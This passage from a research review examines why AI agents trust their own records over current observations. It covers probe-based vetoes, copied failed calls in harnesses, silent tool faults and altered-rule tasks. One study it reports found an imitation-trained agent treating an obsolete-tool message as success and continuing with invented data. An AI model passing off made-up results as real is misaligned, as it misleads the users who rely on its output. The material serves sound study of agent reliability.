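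Each percentage is a share of that input's own effect, so the percentages don't show which input has more influence. The average observation effect in decider-4b was tiny on phones, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues patched only pairs whose log-probabilities differed by more than 0.2. The record doesn't erase the observation, since patching near the end of decider-12b restored 87% to 95% of the observation's effect. The evidence is consistent with the observation having a small influence and the record later adding a larger one. Patching also copies everything at the chosen position, so it doesn't establish that the model uses the particular signal the probe reads.

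Removing the record from the model's input reduces these errors, but it also removes the information about how far the agent has got. When the researchers did this on phones, decider-4b wrongly accepted only 2% of failed steps, but it also failed to declare 93% of the finished tasks complete. Deleting the record partway through the model's computation worked no better. From layer 20 onwards, the deletion changed nothing, presumably because the record's content had already spread to the model's representations of the text that came after it.

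### A veto built on the probe

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then used the probe to override the model. Their method, EVIGATE, converts the probe's weighted sum of a middle layer's activations into an estimated probability that the last step worked. When the model proposes to commit and this probability is below a threshold, the software blocks the choice and takes the model's next-best option that doesn't commit. The model has already computed these activations, so the check adds at most about 2% to the response time.

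The researchers tested the veto while agents were running, with decider-4b choosing the actions. They made 30% of the relevant actions fail silently in ALFWorld and WebShop, and 40% of first attempts in a text simulation of a phone. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Condition | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Asking the model whether the step worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
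| Probe fitted on the matched versions | not run | 58.2 | 2.5 |
| Probe fitted on states like the agent's own | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |
| Random vetoes at a similar rate | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |

Despite its size, the 18.7-point gain in ALFWorld is the weakest evidence that the probe picked the right decisions. About 80% of the steps it checked there had really failed, so blocking steps at random and retrying worked almost as well. The WebShop result is better evidence, though the gain was 10 more successes in 200 tasks. After a veto, the WebShop agent often did something else instead of selecting the missing option, so detecting a failure didn't guarantee that the agent would fix it.

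The probe also failed to transfer. When the researchers fitted it on the matched versions, where it had scored perfectly, it blocked 95% of purchases by the running WebShop agent and cut the agent's success rate to 2.5%. The first probe had therefore not learned a general sign of failure. Using a few hundred states from the agent itself to fit the probe fixed the problem.

Fine-tuning had the same limit. After training on matched phone versions, decider-4b declared 47% of falsely claimed tasks in unfamiliar apps complete, down from 91%, but it did not improve in ALFWorld or WebShop. Training on enough examples from all three domains reduced errors in each. The model seems to learn what failure looks like in each domain rather than a general rule that observations take priority over records.

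Asking the model directly, the simplest alternative in the table, matched the probe in two of the three settings. In those settings, the model could state that the step had failed when asked, but without the question it would still have committed.

### Right facts, wrong action

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, used such questions to separate misreading from bad decisions. They tested 17 fast systems, most of them decision models, and the reasoning model GPT-6.1 on 19,663 moments from agent runs. For each moment, they asked separately for the next action and for facts about the situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came at moments where the system answered every factual question correctly.

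GPT-6.1 made 85% of its errors when it had all the facts right, which is less striking than it sounds because these systems rarely misread anything. It answered all the factual questions correctly at 94% of the moments, so 94% of its errors would have fallen at those moments if misreading had no effect on its actions. It chose a wrong action 10.5% of the time when it had all the facts right and about 30% of the time when it didn't. Misreading made errors much more likely, but it was too rare to account for most of them. The share of errors made with the facts right will tend to rise as models get better at reading, whether or not their decisions improve.

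The facts in question may also be insufficient. The accounts agent could answer correctly that the payment fell short and that the account holds $9,997.50, and still not know whether to wait, pay again or switch to cents. Li and colleagues give an exact condition for when a set of factual questions can support a diagnosis. Take all the situations S in which the correct answers are the same, and let G(s) be the set of correct actions in situation s. The answers are sufficient only if

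⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, over all s in S

which means that at least one action is right in every one of those situations.

They generated situations that meet this condition and found that models failed to combine facts. Models that could read every fact, and could choose perfectly when given the facts alone, lost 20 to 45 percentage points of accuracy when they had to do both from the agent's history. Giving them their own factual answers recovered 15 to 28 points. Accuracy rose to between 96% and 100% when ordinary code chose the action from those answers, which shows that in these cases the models had the information but failed to apply it.

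On the benchmark's ordinary situations, supplying the correct facts added at most 7 points for all but two systems. In ALFWorld, telling Jev the next sub-goal added 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5. Many of these errors therefore seem to come from not knowing what to do next rather than from trusting a record over an observation.

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, found a similar gap in much larger models that explain their decisions. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, including demand, port congestion and supplier health, affect its costs, and it can infer them from a weekly dashboard. Each week it places an order and must write down its reasons, and a second model notes which conditions the agent names as problems.

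Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 all named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week of their start. Deb and Krishnan measured the quality of their decisions separately:

skill = (C_floor − C_agent) / (C_floor − C_reference)

Each C is a total cost. The floor is a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning sign. The reference is a program that reads the same dashboard as the agent, updates the probability of each hidden condition by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the lowest cost in simulated futures. It is not given the hidden conditions, but it is given their exact probabilities of changing, which the agent has only in outline. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, but Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23, so on average the last two did worse than the floor.

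Some failures were underreactions. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a congested port but ordered nothing, even though its shelves were empty, because it had 104 units in transit. Those units were stuck behind the same congestion. Others were overreactions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised a two-week canal closure and placed orders for 80 units, although it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way.

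When problems lasted many weeks, 34% to 43% of the weeks with a correct diagnosis still ended with the agent out of stock. Deb and Krishnan point out that these figures don't measure inaction. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had diagnosed the problem than in weeks when it had missed it, because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand. Sea freight also takes at least three weeks, so a shortage may result from a much earlier order.

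The detection rates also have a weakness, since they don't account for false alarms. A model that named every condition every week would detect every problem immediately, and might overspend on protection. This could help explain why the two models with the lowest skill were also the quickest to name problems. A model can also name a problem without understanding its effects. Claude Sonnet 5 knew that the port was congested but misjudged what this meant for its own shipments, so its error was one of belief as much as of action.

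*DISCERN* (2026) separates noticing a problem from diagnosing it, using 71 scientific tasks into which the researchers had injected a problem. GPT-4.1 diagnosed the problem and acted on it in 11 of the tasks. In another 35 it noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, so in most of its failures it had no correct diagnosis to act on. The other seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, together diagnosed and acted correctly in about 62% of their attempts.

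### An outdated map against the current one

A record can also be wrong because the world has changed since the agent wrote it. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, tested this with FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid of ice and dies if it steps into a hole. They gave the agent a memory with one entry for each of the 64 squares, such as "SAFE at (2,5)", and then turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice. At every step, the agent also received a complete and correct description of the current grid, so it did not need the memory.

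The table shows how often agents died when the changes came in clusters and the grid was described in text. For the last column, the model first checked each memory entry against the current grid, and the software removed the entries the model flagged as outdated.

| Model | Unfiltered memory | No memory | Filtered memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 28.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
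| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 1.6% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o died more than twice as often with its outdated memory as with no memory. Its fatal runs averaged 8.5 steps and its successful ones 14.5, as one would expect if it was following the memory straight into the new holes. Yet it was good at finding the outdated entries when asked. For changes made before the game began, its F1 score, which combines the share of outdated entries it found with the share of its flags that were right, was above 0.91 out of 1. Like the direct question to the decision models, this check was a separate request, so it does not show whether GPT-4o detected the outdated entries while it was moving.

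The table gives some support to the idea that better models are less vulnerable, since outdated memory made little difference to Qwen3.6-Plus. The GLM-5.1 figures may be unreliable, because the model's success rates with filtered memory and with no memory were identical to three decimal places in all three versions of the test, which would be an odd coincidence in separate runs.

Sun and Zhang argue that once outdated entries are removed from memory, the remaining problem is choosing a safe action. They report that whenever GPT-4o died on a changed square despite filtering, its F1 score in that run was above 0.9, and they conclude that it had flagged the outdated entry and stepped into the hole anyway. But an average of nine entries were outdated, and an agent that missed one of nine and made no other mistake would still score 0.94. The missed entry could have been the fatal one, and their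 appendix attributes some of the deaths to missed entries. Two other results support their claim better. Replacing GPT-4o's labels with perfect ones brought no detectable improvement, and GPT-4o died in 28% of games played without memory. In some of these games, the agent walked into a hole that was visible in its current observation and that no record contradicted.

Some models failed at an earlier step, reading the observation. When GLM-5.1 was given the grid as a picture, its F1 score fell to 0.067. It flagged 4.5% of the "safe" entries for squares that had become holes and 5.0% of those for squares that were still safe, so the picture made almost no difference to its answers. Its explanations described dark holes as light blue ice, in agreement with the memory, and it reported complete confidence every time. An agent that misreads the observation in this way behaves the same as one that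 reads it correctly but acts on its memory.

### Predicting failure from whole runs

If models represent their failures internally, a probe might be able to detect a failing run before it ends. Several researchers have reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 for predictors of agent failure. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that predictors can reach such scores by identifying hard tasks.

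Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, and fails once on the first and nine times on the second. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. It has no idea which run of either task will fail. The overall score is a weighted average:

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

A_within compares failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model, A_cross compares all other pairs of failed and successful runs, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, w was below 0.07%. On one collection, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate in other runs scored 0.945 overall and, by construction, exactly 0.5 within tasks.

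They then trained linear probes on the activations of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, after one, three, five and ten turns. Each model had attempted 500 software tasks ten times. The probes' average score within tasks was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, barely better than guessing. The Laguna data were enough to rule out a score of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal. The activations did reveal which software project the agent was working on, with an AUROC of up to 1.00, and almost exactly how long the run had been so far.

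Studies of written reasoning have found similar results. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports a pre-registered test in which features of a model's internal activity did not detectably improve a prediction based on problem difficulty. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3's solutions to mathematics problems were correct. For the 8B model, the probe still rated the wrong solution as probably right in 81% of the cases where a single step had made the correct answer unreachable. None of their individual probes located that step better than a rule based on solution length.

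Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did find some signals later in runs and in weaker agents. Predictors based on the visible text and actions of Llama 3 agents scored 0.517 within tasks after two turns and 0.653 after twenty. Across 17 models in another collection, the failures of more capable models were harder to predict. For Laguna, they estimated that stopping runs likely to fail would let the agent solve more tasks on the same budget only if the monitor scored at least roughly 0.84 to 0.93 after five turns.

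These negative results don't contradict the probe results on decision models, because the two kinds of probe predict different things. A run that eventually fails may go well for its first ten turns, so the activations at that stage would have no failure to represent. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues probed only for whether the last step had worked, and their matched versions kept difficulty constant. To test the view on full-scale agents, researchers would have to make one action fail silently in some runs of a task but not others, then probe the activations right after the agent reads the evidence.

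## The view that the fault lies in how failures are recorded and signalled

A model learns of a failure only through the text its tools and harness supply, and that text can mislead it in two ways. After an explicit error, the harness normally appends the failed call along with the error message, so the next prompt contains an exact copy of the mistake. After a silent failure, the text looks the same as after a success. On this view, these two defects cause much of what looks like inattention, and better software could remove it without changing the model.

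Suppose the payment tool renames an argument and rejects the accounts agent's call. The context then holds the rejected call word for word, next to a short error message. If the tool instead starts reading amounts as cents, it returns "ok". If it returned "paid $2.50", the agent could see the shortfall without checking the balance.

### Corrective gain

Gumaan measured what the copied call does to the model's next step. The measure, corrective gain, compares how likely the model is to write the failed call before and after the failure enters its context:

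G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here a is the failed call, o is the error message, C is the context before the attempt, and π is the probability that the model writes a. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of 2.72. G is positive if the record of the failure has made the same mistake less likely, and negative if it has made it more likely. Gumaan calls the negative case feedback inversion.

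In the main test, models used twelve simulated office tools, including ones for files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan altered correct calls in fixed ways, such as dropping a required argument or making a tool's name plural, so every model faced the same mistakes. The table also gives two measures that are easier to interpret. The repeat probability is the probability that a model picks the failed call when its only other options are the correct call and two other wrong ones. Exact repeats are cases where the model would write the failed call character for character if it always took its most probable token.

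| Model | Parameters | Corrective gain (nats) | Repeat probability, before and after | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 billion | −23.9 | 0.14, 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | −18.6 | 0.12, 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | −13.9 | 0.01, 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | −21.5 | 0.01, 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | −12.4 | 0.01, 0.25 | 0% |
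| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | −13.9 | 0.05, 0.48 | 27% |

The gain is negative for every model, and each model shows a negative gain on at least 90% of items. The average is −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 per token, which implies calls of about 17 tokens. Since e^1.03 ≈ 2.8, the record makes each token of the failed call 2.8 times as likely on average. Over the whole call, the factor is e^17.38, or about 35 million. The factor can be this large because any particular wrong call is very unlikely at first. A call with a probability of one in a billion before the attempt would have a probability of about 3.5% after it.

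The correct call also becomes more likely, by 4.3 nats, because it shares most of its text with the failed call, but the failed call gains 13.1 nats more. This gain is more consistent across models than exact repeats are, since nearly all the exact repeats come from the three SmolLM2 models.

### Copying and meaning

A record of failure puts the text of the call in front of the model, and it also says that the call failed. To separate the two effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, which acknowledges the call without saying how it went:

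Δ_copy = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, n)) − log π(a | C)

Δ_meaning = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o)) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, n))

The two terms add up to −G. On the office tools, the copying term averaged 14.50 nats and the meaning term 2.84, so copying accounts for 83% of the effect (14.50 / 17.38). The meaning term is positive, so the error message made the failed call slightly more likely than the neutral message did. Gumaan suggests this is because an explanation of the error has to name the tool and the argument again.

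The three smallest models also repaired short Python programs, given real error output from the interpreter. The gain was again about −1 nat per token. For SmolLM2-360M, the error output made the failed program 0.67 nats less likely, but copying had made it 71 nats more likely.

Further tests on two of the models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, support the view that copying is important. Neither shortening the error message to a bare category nor expanding it to name the correct argument made a detectable difference. But adding a second failure with the same call made another repeat 3.3 nats more likely. When the record instead showed a different wrong call failing, the original call was 13.7 nats less likely than under the standard record, so most of the effect depends on the particular text in the context.

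The split doesn't establish Gumaan's conclusion that the problem is in the harness and not in the model's grasp of error messages. A model that understood the message and acted on it would have a negative meaning term large enough to outweigh the copying. One would also expect a term near zero from a model that took nothing from the message. The numbers show where the extra probability comes from, but not whether a model that understood the message better would have resisted it. The practical argument for changing the harness is stronger, since a developer can remove the copy from the context much more easily than retrain the model.

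### Changing the record

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks under six harnesses, with up to six steps per task. The agent always output its most probable token. The second column gives the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failed action, and the third gives the share of runs that used up all their steps and contained a repeated action.

| Harness | Exact repeats | Ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
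|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Standard record, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Failed call replaced by a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Standard record, failed calls blocked | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description, failed calls blocked | 7% | 4% | 33% |

The instruction not to repeat failed calls leaves the text of the failed call in place. The model has to obey a prohibition on text it can still copy, and earlier research found that language models are poor at this. On fixed test items, the instruction changed the log-probability of a repeat by only 0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Exact repeats fell from 31% to 24%, which is also within the margin of error. But agents with the instruction solved 14 tasks, compared with 10 without it, and Gumaan has no explanation for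 the improvement.

Deleting the attempt fails because it restores the exact context in which the model made the mistake, and a model that always takes its most probable token will make it again. The 80% repetition rate is close to the maximum of 83%, since even an agent that fails in the same way at all six steps repeats itself in only five of them. Random sampling would add some variation, so deletion might do less harm in agents that use it.

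Describing a failed call instead of quoting it avoids both problems. The harness writes that attempt 1 failed, which tool it used and what kind of error occurred. This changes the context without adding anything for the model to copy. Across all six models, descriptions raised the average corrective gain from −17.4 to −4.1 nats, a 76% reduction in magnitude. The diagnosis itself wasn't responsible, since a bare note that an attempt had failed worked slightly better on the two models that Gumaan compared. But the model still needs a diagnosis to find the right call, and may sometimes need the original text, for example to see which character of a date was wrong.

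Blocking prevents the model, as it writes, from completing any string that has already failed. This stops the loop but doesn't lead the model to reconsider. In one task, the agent had to save a converted distance to a file. Under the standard harness, it sent the same malformed call five times. With blocking, it sent the call once and then kept adding pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument.

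The deletion result also complicates the main claim. An agent whose failed attempts were deleted repeated itself far more often than an agent with the standard record (80% against 31%), so the standard record helped considerably with the agent's own mistakes. The fixed items probably gave a different result because no model would have written the failed call on any of them before the failure appeared in the context. In the free runs, the failed call was by definition the model's first choice. Feedback inversion may therefore apply mainly to calls that the model would not otherwise have written. The free runs support a weaker claim, that the standard record reduces repetition less than a better one would.

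None of the harnesses that acted on the copied text solved more tasks than the standard one. In 18% of its actions, the agent wrote prose, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, where the harness required a call. Rearranging the context is unlikely to fix that.

### Larger models

All six models have 1.7 billion parameters or fewer because Gumaan ran the study on a laptop without a graphics processor. Commercial agents generally run on much larger models. In the SmolLM2 family, the inversion weakens from −23.9 to −13.9 nats as the models grow, because copying decreases while the meaning term hardly changes. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this figure, which ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out.

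The evidence from larger models is indirect. Kraishan, whose agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, found three or more identical calls in a row in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials with a fault. This suggests long loops are rare in such models. However, each fault affected only one call, so an identical retry would often have worked and ended the loop. The count also excludes agents that repeat a failed call once and then move on. Runs of three or more calls to the same tool, usually with changed arguments, were much more common, at 12.5% to 22.2%.

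Two studies that Gumaan cites suggest the opposite. Yang (2026) fitted a model to data from SWE-bench Verified and estimated that the error rate is 7.1 times as high when a failed attempt remains in the context. Task difficulty could explain some of that ratio, since hard tasks produce more failed attempts. Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave an embodied agent degraded observations while it worked on a mechanical puzzle. Its success rate rose by a factor of up to 2.85, which they attribute to fewer repetitive loops. Neither study isolates the effect of the copied call. That would require repeating the corrective-gain measurement on a large open model, which takes only a few hundred passes.

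### A broken calculator

A silent failure produces no error message for the harness to record. In *Tools Fail*, an early test of how models cope with such failures, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave language models a calculator that returned wrong answers.

The researchers generated 300 equations with three integers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). In the prompt, they included a wrong calculator result, made by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. With the broken calculator, accuracy fell as much as 47% below the same models' accuracy without a tool. The models tended to copy the wrong result and make up a justification for it.

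Accuracy rose when the prompt included a warning that the tool was sometimes wrong and an instruction to verify the tool's output. Among models that reasoned step by step, accuracy went from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5, from 60% to 84% for Command-R+ and from 29% to 42% for Command-R. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, already at 86% and 93%, gained two or three points.

Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject results, half of which were correct. Without any warning or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were right 92% of the time and GPT-3.5 79% of the time. Like the decision models that could identify a failed step when asked, these models were better at judging a result than at acting on that judgement during a task. The models are now old, and arithmetic is an unusually favourable case because a model can work out the answer itself. An agent looking up a stranger's phone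 number cannot check the result this way.

### Explicit and silent faults in agents

Researchers have since compared explicit and silent failures in agents using fault injection, the practice of deliberately making a tool fail at a chosen point. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts a call and returns an error or a wrong value instead of the real result.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark built on this principle. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which are either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. An explicit fault returns an error such as HTTP 404, while a silent one returns a well-formed but wrong value, such as a negative number of items in stock. A transient fault affects only the first call, so a retry solves it. A permanent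 fault makes the tool useless, so the agent has to take another route, or stop if there isn't one. All models receive the same faulty responses.

The nine models include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The main measure is the recovery rate, the share of encountered faults to which the agent responded with a valid strategy. The table shows the average rate across models when the prompt warned that tools might fail and explained how to recover. The figures for silent faults are derived from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.

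| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

An error message raises the recovery rate by 54 percentage points when a retry is enough, and by 21 points when the agent needs a new plan. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a floor effect, because recovery from permanent faults is already poor when the tool reports them. That poor recovery is also a problem for the harness view. In this condition (the upper right cell), the environment reported the failure clearly, the prompt explained what to do, and in most tasks another route existed, but agents still recovered less than half of the time. Zhu and colleagues describe many unnecessary calls during recovery. Copying earlier calls may have caused some of them, but the study didn't measure how many were exact repeats.

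Kraishan's experiment separates noticing a fault from recovering from it. Its tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with working simulations of systems such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. The software injected a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed argument or a corrupted value. To corrupt a value, it shifted a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, without changing the underlying state.

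Agents noticed each of the three explicit faults about 91% of the time, even though the faults call for different responses. They noticed corrupted values much less often. Timing doesn't explain the difference, since timeouts and corrupted values both typically occurred at the second step. Kraishan infers that agents watch for error messages more than they check whether the returned data make sense.

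Recovery followed a different pattern. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the share of runs that ended in the usual state, to 39.9%, compared with 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. After a corrupted value, the share was 60.4%, but this figure can overstate recovery. If the agent only reads a wrong value and passes it on to the user, the environment doesn't change, so the run would still count as recovered.

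Kraishan also tested a warning, adding a line to the prompt that asked the two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan suggests that the disclaimer in the calculator study worked because those models had only one result to judge, while an agent in the middle of a task also has a plan to carry out. But the ToolMaze agents were also in the middle of tasks, and the warning in their prompt improved every model's results, by 1.5% to 20.8%. That prompt also explained how to recover, so it could have helped agents that had already noticed the fault. A general request to be careful seems to help less than specific advice about what to do when a tool fails.

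### The same signal after different training

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that training makes a large difference to how agents respond to the same signal, which suggests that the signal is not the whole problem. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places in Beijing with twelve lookup and calculation tools. One version learned by imitating successful runs, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries the tasks itself and receives a reward for correct answers.

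Two of their tests compare an explicit failure with a silent one. In the error-return test, the main tool returns an error code or an error trace, and the agent should switch to an equivalent tool. In the null-return test, the main tool returns an empty value without any warning. The researchers scored adaptation as

AES = e^−(n − 1)

where n is the number of invalid attempts with the old tool. An agent that switches after one attempt scores 1, and an agent that needs three scores 0.14. Both versions did worse when the feedback was ambiguous, as with an empty value, and the problem grew as training went on. The better they fitted the training tasks, the less they explored when a tool returned nothing useful.

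The versions differed most when the feedback was clearest. In a third test, the environment returned a message that a tool was obsolete and named its replacement. The version trained by reinforcement learning generally switched tools, while the imitation-trained version often treated the message as a successful result and continued with invented data. Compared with the unaltered environment, accuracy in this test fell by 8.5 percentage points for the original Qwen2.5-7B and by 45.3 points for the imitation-trained version after 800 training steps. When Lv and colleagues mixed disturbed runs into the imitation data, the loss shrank to 5.3 points.

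The message was the same in every case, so the harness can't explain these differences. Lv and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on successful runs learns that observations always confirm its actions. This explanation is close to the habit view. Still, most agents seem to need a clear signal, since the version that did well with explicit guidance also did poorly with empty values.

### Should a capable agent notice anyway?

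One reply to the harness view is that real tools will always fail silently now and then, and that a competent agent should recognise an implausible result without an error message. People using calculators notice gross errors because they know roughly how large the answer should be. In some of Kraishan's trials the evidence was just as plain, such as a fuel level that exceeded the capacity of the vehicle's tank or a stock symbol that didn't match the company in the question. An agent could catch these errors without any change to the harness, and GPT-4's results on the calculator suggest that models had some of the necessary ability in 2024.

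The reply works only when something in the context makes the result implausible. A share price that is 20% too low still looks reasonable, and an agent that has never seen the true price can't be expected to question it. Agents probably missed some of the corrupted values for this reason. A low detection rate for silent failures therefore reflects both a lack of evidence and poor judgment.

Suspicion also has a cost. Suppose that one result in 100 is corrupted, and that agents report problems at the rates Kraishan measured, 58.8% for corrupted values and 26.8% for successful calls. The share of reported problems that are real is then

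0.01 × 0.588 / (0.01 × 0.588 + 0.99 × 0.268) ≈ 2%

An agent that stopped to investigate every suspicion would spend nearly all of that effort on results that were fine. Similarly, the smaller models in the calculator study began to reject many correct answers after a warning. A check inside the tool can be far more precise. The developer of a stock-control service knows that a quantity can't be negative, and can add one line of code that raises an explicit error instead of silently returning a negative number.

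Models may also find different errors implausible than people do. Sun and colleagues found that models rejected wrong calculator results more often when more characters had changed, while the size of the numerical error mattered much less. By that standard, 119 is further from 123 than −123 is, because two characters differ instead of one. However, the larger models detected most of the wrong results even for equations they couldn't solve themselves.

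Better models may therefore depend less on error messages, but ToolMaze suggests that this change will be slow. Across its six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. The trend is rough because it comes from only six models of different designs, and it does not measure the effect of better training at a fixed size.

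## The view that better models close the gap, and the evidence from altered rules

Much of the evidence for the other three views comes from small models, like Gumaan's, or older ones, like those in *Hell or High Water*. The most hopeful view is that later models will not have the weaknesses these studies found.

There is a good case that better models will close the gap. Where researchers have compared models, the stronger ones have usually done better. In MIRAGE-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted against the evidence on the screen about a third as often as Llama 3.3 70B, and Sun and Zhang found that an outdated map did little harm to Qwen3.6-Plus. Improvement is also plausible because developers train models to make the kind of inference needed to notice an error. To see that a balance of $9,997.50 is wrong, for example, the accounts agent has to work out what the balance should have been.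 If the view is right, each generation of models should lose less accuracy than the last when a familiar task changes.

Altered-rule tasks measure that loss. The researcher takes a task that models do well and states a different rule for it, such as addition in base 9. The model's expectation comes from its training, and the prompt states the contradiction plainly. If the model ignores it, the cause can't be a tool that reported nothing or a badly kept record.

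### Eleven tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, provide the early baseline. They describe a task as a function

f_w : X → Y

where X is the set of inputs, Y is the set of outputs, and w is the "world", meaning the conditions that everyone normally takes for granted. The researchers kept the task f and changed w. They did this for 11 tasks, which included running programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, finding chords on a retuned guitar, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. A model that has learned the general procedure should do about as well in either world.

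In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and the left-hand digit of a two-digit number counts nines. To add 27 + 35, a model should start with the units, where 7 + 5 = 12, which is one nine and three left over, so it should write 3 and carry 1. The nines give 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. (In ordinary notation, this is 25 + 32 = 57, and 57 = 6 × 9 + 3.) A model that adds in base 10 out of habit gets 62, which is also a valid base-9 number. Sums that don't require carrying have the same answer in both bases, so only sums that carry can expose the habit.

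A wrong answer could also mean that the model didn't understand what base 9 is. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, an easier question about the same altered rules. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, 20 comes after 18, so a model that answers 19 hasn't understood the rule.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums, in percent. In the column for worked examples, the prompt contained 16 solved sums in the relevant base.

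| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | With 16 worked examples | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 could usually give the next number in base 9 but got most of the base-9 sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarely used. This suggests that familiarity mattered more than similarity to base 10. The other models did far worse, and the Claude model of the time got under 1% of the base-9 sums right.

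The other tasks showed similar losses. GPT-4 predicted the output of 73.5% of ordinary Python programs but only 24.8% when lists started from 1. In the drawing task, the researchers asked for code that draws a house upside down, with a line from the top of the picture moved to the bottom. GPT-4 moved the line but left the house upright.

These results date from early 2023 and don't show how current models perform. The worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's base-9 score, so it could apply the rule better than its score with the bare instruction suggested. The altered tasks may also be harder. Wu and colleagues concede that base-9 sums tend to have more digits, and that a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first recall the usual one and then transpose it. They didn't test people, who would presumably also slow down or make mistakes in base 9. Some of the large gap would therefore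 remain even in a reasoner with no habit of falling back on the usual rules.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

Two years later, the strongest models available were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on puzzles for children. Its benchmark, RoR-Bench, includes 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, each with an original and an altered version. In one original, two cars set out from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the solver must work out when they meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. The altered problems are no harder than the originals, and many are easier.

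OpenAI's o1 solved 86.1% of the original problems and 29.9% of the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Extended reasoning didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25.1% on the altered problems with it and 26.8% without. Better models scored somewhat higher on the altered problems but much higher on the originals, so the gap widened from 22 points for the small Qwen2.5-7B to 56 points for o1, contrary to the view that better models close it.

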